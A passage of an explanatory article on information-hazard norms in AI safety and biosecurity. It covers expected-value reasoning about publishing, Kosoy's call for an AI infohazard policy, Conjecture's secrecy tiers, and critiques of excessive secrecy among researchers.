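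He doubted that suppression usually backfires, because journalists repeat the same few examples and nobody hears about the attempts that succeed. Jansen and Martin, in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, describe tactics that censors use to reduce outrage, such as hiding the censorship itself. But even a small backfire can do damage if the wrong community hears about it. Bradshaw cites a diving company that sued the owners of a scuba forum over complaints about its equipment. The case never became national news, but it reached divers, the people whose opinion mattered to the company.

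This makes it much safer for a researcher to quietly leave a result unpublished than to ask someone else to take one down. Staying quiet is also safer than announcing that she has found something too dangerous to reveal.

### Weighing the options

In a later post, Convergence recommended what it called the "pure expected value" perspective. On this view, a researcher should put a suitable amount of effort into estimating an act's benefits and harms compared with what would happen otherwise, look for a safer version, and go ahead if the expected effect is positive. The estimate doesn't have to be numerical. In Convergence's example, someone invited to give an interview about AI safety might spend half an hour thinking it over, then ask to answer in writing so that trusted people can check the answers. Convergence rejected three alternatives: ignoring possible harms, refusing any act that might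 cause harm, and treating caution as an irritating duty separate from the real work of doing good.

An example with invented numbers shows how expected value could guide a choice among the primer's responses. Suppose publishing a finding would bring 100 units of benefit but carry a 5% chance of misuse, which would do 3,000 units of harm. Publication then has an expected value of 100 − 150 = −50 units. Showing the finding only to vaccine developers, the people best able to use it, would bring 80 units of benefit. If there is a one-in-five chance that they leak it, and a leaked finding is as likely to be misused as a published one, limited sharing has an expected value of 80 − 30 = 50 units. Silence has a value of zero.

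With these numbers, limited sharing is best if the chance of misuse is anywhere between about 0.8% and 13%, so the researcher can make a sound choice without a precise estimate. Publication is best below that range, and silence is best above it. This result depends on the small circle of recipients being enough to achieve most of the benefit of publication. If the finding were a warning that millions of people needed to act on, telling twenty experts might achieve very little.

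The researcher should also correct for the unilateralist's curse. If other people probably have the same finding and have kept quiet, their silence is some evidence that publishing is a bad idea, so she should lower her estimate of the value of publishing. If limited sharing and publication still look about equally good, she should start with limited sharing, since she can publish later.

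## How the primer was received and used

The primer attracted little attention on LessWrong. In August 2026, the site's index page for information hazards listed it with 18 points and four comments. On the same page, Vanessa Kosoy's request for an AI information hazard policy had 68 points, and a policy that the AI safety company Conjecture published in 2022 had 130. The primer had the lowest score of the five posts listed from Convergence's series, while the companion piece had 41 points.

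LessWrong's points are upvotes minus downvotes, with established members' votes counting for more. They measure how much the site's voters liked a post, but not how many people read it or acted differently because of it. They are also only a rough way to compare posts. Conjecture's policy included thanks to several of the best-known people in AI safety for their feedback, and those names would have drawn readers to almost anything, while Convergence was a tiny group that few had heard of.

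Other readers also seem to have preferred the rest of the series. One person on the EA Forum said they would mainly recommend Convergence Analysis' companion piece for explaining the concept. An annual donors' guide to AI safety research linked to the primer in 2020, but summarised the post about how ideas change as people pass them on.

The strongest endorsement came from Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, which wanted to understand information hazards before launching anything. In its list of 85 readings, Nonlinear gave the primer the highest priority score, 10, which only Shevlane and Dafoe's paper shares, and called the primer's heuristic "very useful". Only 35 of the readings have scores, and Bostrom's original paper is not one of them, so the list doesn't rank the primer above it. The rest of Convergence's series scored between 8, for the companion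 piece, and 1, for a post mapping how information hazards relate to downside risks, which Nonlinear dismissed as not very useful in practice.

Nonlinear also published a summary on the EA Forum that reproduces the test and nine of the eleven responses. It leaves out the two borderline ones, developing countermeasures and improving the groups that might use the information. Someone who read only the summary would learn about defences mainly as a reason to tell a few people a secret. Nonlinear estimated that its summaries and the top-priority posts would take one to four hours to read, which is about as much time as Aird and Shovelain thought worthwhile. All this is good evidence that a reader preparing to make such decisions found the primer helpful, but not that the test changed any decision.

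### A request for concrete rules

Seven months after the primer came out, Kosoy asked for more definite guidance in *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (Kosoy, 2020). She works on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and alignment results sometimes also show how to make AI more powerful. She argued that it was unreasonable to expect every researcher to work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest. Organisations might have their own rules, but as far as she knew they did not share them. Rules that made sense for each organisation could still lead to a bad outcome for everyone.

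She wanted a policy to set criteria for publishing and to tell researchers whom to ask for advice and who should see a dangerous result. She also wanted it to cover precautions for testing new algorithms, with stricter ones for algorithms that looked more powerful. She thought researchers should publish most results, because no single group was likely to build safe advanced AI by itself at that stage. In her view, the case for secrecy would become stronger once one group had a real chance of doing so.

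A commenter replied that there was already plenty of discussion, and linked to the primer and to Convergence's mapping post. After skimming the links, Kosoy answered that they seemed potentially valuable but did not seem to propose "concrete guidelines and procedures".

This criticism was a little unfair, because the test is a procedure, but it was right about what comes after the test. Aird and Shovelain had acknowledged that they did not say when to use each response. An alignment researcher with a potent and rare result would finish the primer with eleven options but no particular person to consult.

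The two also disagreed about who should write the rules. The commenter thought it unwise for AI safety researchers to decide what to withhold without involving the wider machine learning community, whose work was also at stake. Kosoy replied that that community was exactly who she wanted to withhold things from. Her position works for her own results, but it offers no way to influence the far larger number of results that other people produce.

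Other participants in the thread tried to supply the missing rules. One suggested grading a result by how much progress it makes towards some missing ingredient of transformative AI, how practical it is and how original it is. Progress and originality are close to the primer's potency and rarity, but they come in degrees. Practicality is a useful addition, because an abstract idea may need years of work before anyone can misuse it. However, a good list of missing ingredients might itself be an information hazard, and keeping it secret would make it hard for a community to debate.

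Another participant offered a numerical rule. It assumes that the outcome depends on whether alignment research reaches some unknown threshold before capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, reaches another. Under the rule, a researcher should publish a result only if its ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress is higher than the ratio for all future research. If everyone else will add 25 units of alignment and 100 of capabilities, the ratio for future research is 0.25. A result that adds 3 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities has a ratio of 0.3, so the researcher should publish it.

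But a reply pointed out that her own future work belongs in the comparison too. If she is going to add 50 units of alignment and only 10 of capabilities, the ratio for all future research is 75 to 110, or about 0.68, and the same result fails. Holding it back leaves more time for her better results to arrive. This rule gives a clearer answer than the primer does for results that both help and harm. However, nobody can measure the units, and researchers may well overrate their own work when they guess.

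In the longest comment, a reader doubted that any policy written in advance would work, since a new insight is by definition unexpected. The reader preferred that researchers consult a few senior colleagues before deciding. The standard would then depend on the most careless organisation instead of the most careless person, which is an improvement but doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse. The reader also proposed publishing some results under a pseudonym, or publishing them normally without promoting them. Another reader objected that a new method of comparing writing styles could expose many pseudonyms at once.

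Kosoy accepted that any policy would have to be voluntary, because authors who disliked it could publish elsewhere. She thought people who pledged to follow it might be trusted more and so get access to unpublished work.

Such arrangements need a place to share things privately. Two weeks after the primer appeared, Ben Pace wrote in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (March 2020) that LessWrong's engineers had considered features that would let authors publish in several stages. He mentioned AI capabilities and bioweapons as areas where this might matter.

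### How one company made rules for itself

Nearly two years after Kosoy's post, Conjecture still found that very few posts on the forum had turned discussion of information hazards into a policy people could follow. It published its own in July 2022, after taking comments from Kosoy and others. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can).

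Under the policy, every project is secret, private or public. A secret project is open only to people named on a written list. Members of named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation, may know about a private project. Staff may discuss a public project with anyone but should still use discretion. Each secret or private project has a document that records who has access and which details they may share more widely.

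The company justified this by arguing that the risk of a leak grows with the number of employees. Even if each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 will do so is only 21%.

Conjecture made its chief executive, Connor Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", who knows about all secret and private projects. It also named three people to succeed him, in order. When a project starts, he and the project's leader decide its secrecy level together. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and he has to justify a refusal. The policy recommends secrecy by default for any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities.

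Relaxing a classification is harder. A secret project becomes private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. For a private project to become public, all its members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy. Anyone who proposes tightening access must make a case for it, and Conjecture warns in the policy that tightening access may draw attention to the information. Every quarter, the whole company discusses how the policy is working, and project leaders can check that the access lists are up to date.

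Conjecture's policy supplies much of what the primer lacks. Employees know whom to ask about a worrying idea, and nobody can publish on their own judgement alone. The policy also deals with attention hazards better than the primer's test does. One of its examples of a dangerous leak is letting outsiders know that the company is interested in a published technique for training networks faster. A researcher who asked only whether the technique was rare might see no problem, since it was already published, but Conjecture reasoned that outsiders who learned of its interest would know where to look.

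The drawback of Conjecture's policy is a strong bias towards withholding. Under the primer, a researcher can publish as normal unless a finding is potent and rare, whereas Conjecture's employees keep findings secret by default and need unanimous agreement to share them. One excessively cautious member can therefore keep a harmless result private indefinitely. The coordinator also has a great deal of power, because he can veto new members of a secret project and decides whether a leak was intentional. An intentional leak is grounds for immediate dismissal. The policy applies to senior staff too, and the coordinator's first successor would judge any accusation against him, but would then be judging his own boss.

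### Critics of caution, and the case for more of it

Later critics of information hazard norms objected to habits of secrecy in AI safety and biosecurity generally. They were not writing about the primer, but some of their objections apply to its test.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who blogs under his first name, made the fullest case. He was once fairly convinced of the need for secrecy, but changed his mind after seeing how it worked in practice. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023), he argued that people who claim to have a dangerous idea appear both brilliant and responsible, and that others cannot refute the claim because they are not allowed to see the idea. As a result, he thought, people make such claims too often, whether or not they are sincere.

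He had repeatedly heard of "super infohazardous" ideas that, once he was told what they were, turned out to have been in the machine learning literature for years, where they had produced mixed results. The people who came up with them had rarely searched the literature properly. Checking whether an idea is new seems a waste of time if you think it is too dangerous to pursue. An idea may also seem to be missing from the literature because several doctoral students tried it, failed and published nothing.

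This bears on counterfactual rarity. Lewis and Nonlinear warned researchers against assuming that others know what they know, while Beren found AI researchers wrongly assuming that others don't. A specialist may make both mistakes, overestimating what criminals know and underestimating what rival specialists know. A thorough literature search guards against underestimating what others know, usually without revealing anything to anyone, so it should come before any decision to keep an idea secret.

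Beren also thought that secrecy rests on the mistaken idea that a lone genius solves the problem, when most progress comes from large numbers of people building on each other's work. If new results had been shared only with the machine learning experts of 2012, he argued, almost everyone who has contributed since would have been shut out. A small circle of trusted reviewers would be overwhelmed with requests and would miss insights from unknown outsiders, such as Einstein when he worked in a patent office. Like Kantrowitz, he worried that secrecy protects leaders from criticism and hides misconduct.

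Beren would call something an information hazard only with strong evidence that it advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works on real systems at scale, is not already fairly well known in the field, and has no implications for safety. The first and third conditions resemble potency and rarity. The other two are too demanding. Testing an idea at scale may mean building the thing one is worried about, and the last condition would exempt an enormous advance in capabilities if it also had a small use in safety research. Beren himself said that a researcher who finds a way to train AI a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

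He relies on personal observation, so he can't show how common these failures are, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. His argument about lone geniuses is weaker. Fields differ, and Claude Shannon worked out the central results of information theory largely by himself. Caution also doesn't require a belief in geniuses, because an ordinary researcher can stumble on something important. If capabilities researchers are likely to find the same idea eventually, an alignment researcher can leave it alone and work on something else in the meantime. Little is lost by waiting if there is other useful work to do, and nothing is lost if the idea was wrong.

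In biosecurity, the main complaint is that caution keeps newcomers ignorant. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an EA Forum post, describes junior people who defer to senior ones without understanding their reasons and fixate on a few approved projects, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light. Even those projects need open argument. Advanced respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, at $500 each, and last around five years. To justify that spending, advocates have to explain what kind of pandemic would require the respirators, which they feel unable to do. One professor sympathetic to the movement could not see how its members expected to solve a problem they couldn't describe.

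The post suggests a manual, a hotline for newcomers unsure what they may say, and a private online forum. A grantmaker replied that time, relations with donors and public relations also keep organisations quiet, and that these obstacles would be easier to remove. This fits Lewis's view that much of the field's discretion has causes other than worries about information hazards. Those worries may still have hurt recruitment. In tylermjohn's EA Forum thread, one participant blamed them for the shortage of routes into work on the worst biological risks. Another agreed that they had "smothered a lot of talent development", but thought that the money and excitement in AI had probably done more to draw people away.

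Some people in AI safety want alignment researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. They reason that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, so almost any insight will help the first group more. They object even to publishing ideas that are already public, because a well-known idea can still gain attention, and to publishing minor results, because many small contributions add up. On this view the primer is too permissive, since it lets a researcher publish anything of low potency.

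The point about attention is sound, but the general policy would probably backfire. Only the most safety-minded researchers would follow it, so it would deprive alignment researchers of much of what they learn from each other and withhold only a small part of what the companies building powerful AI read. Supporters of the policy concede that there is no good private channel for sharing such work, and advise people to keep their ideas to themselves.
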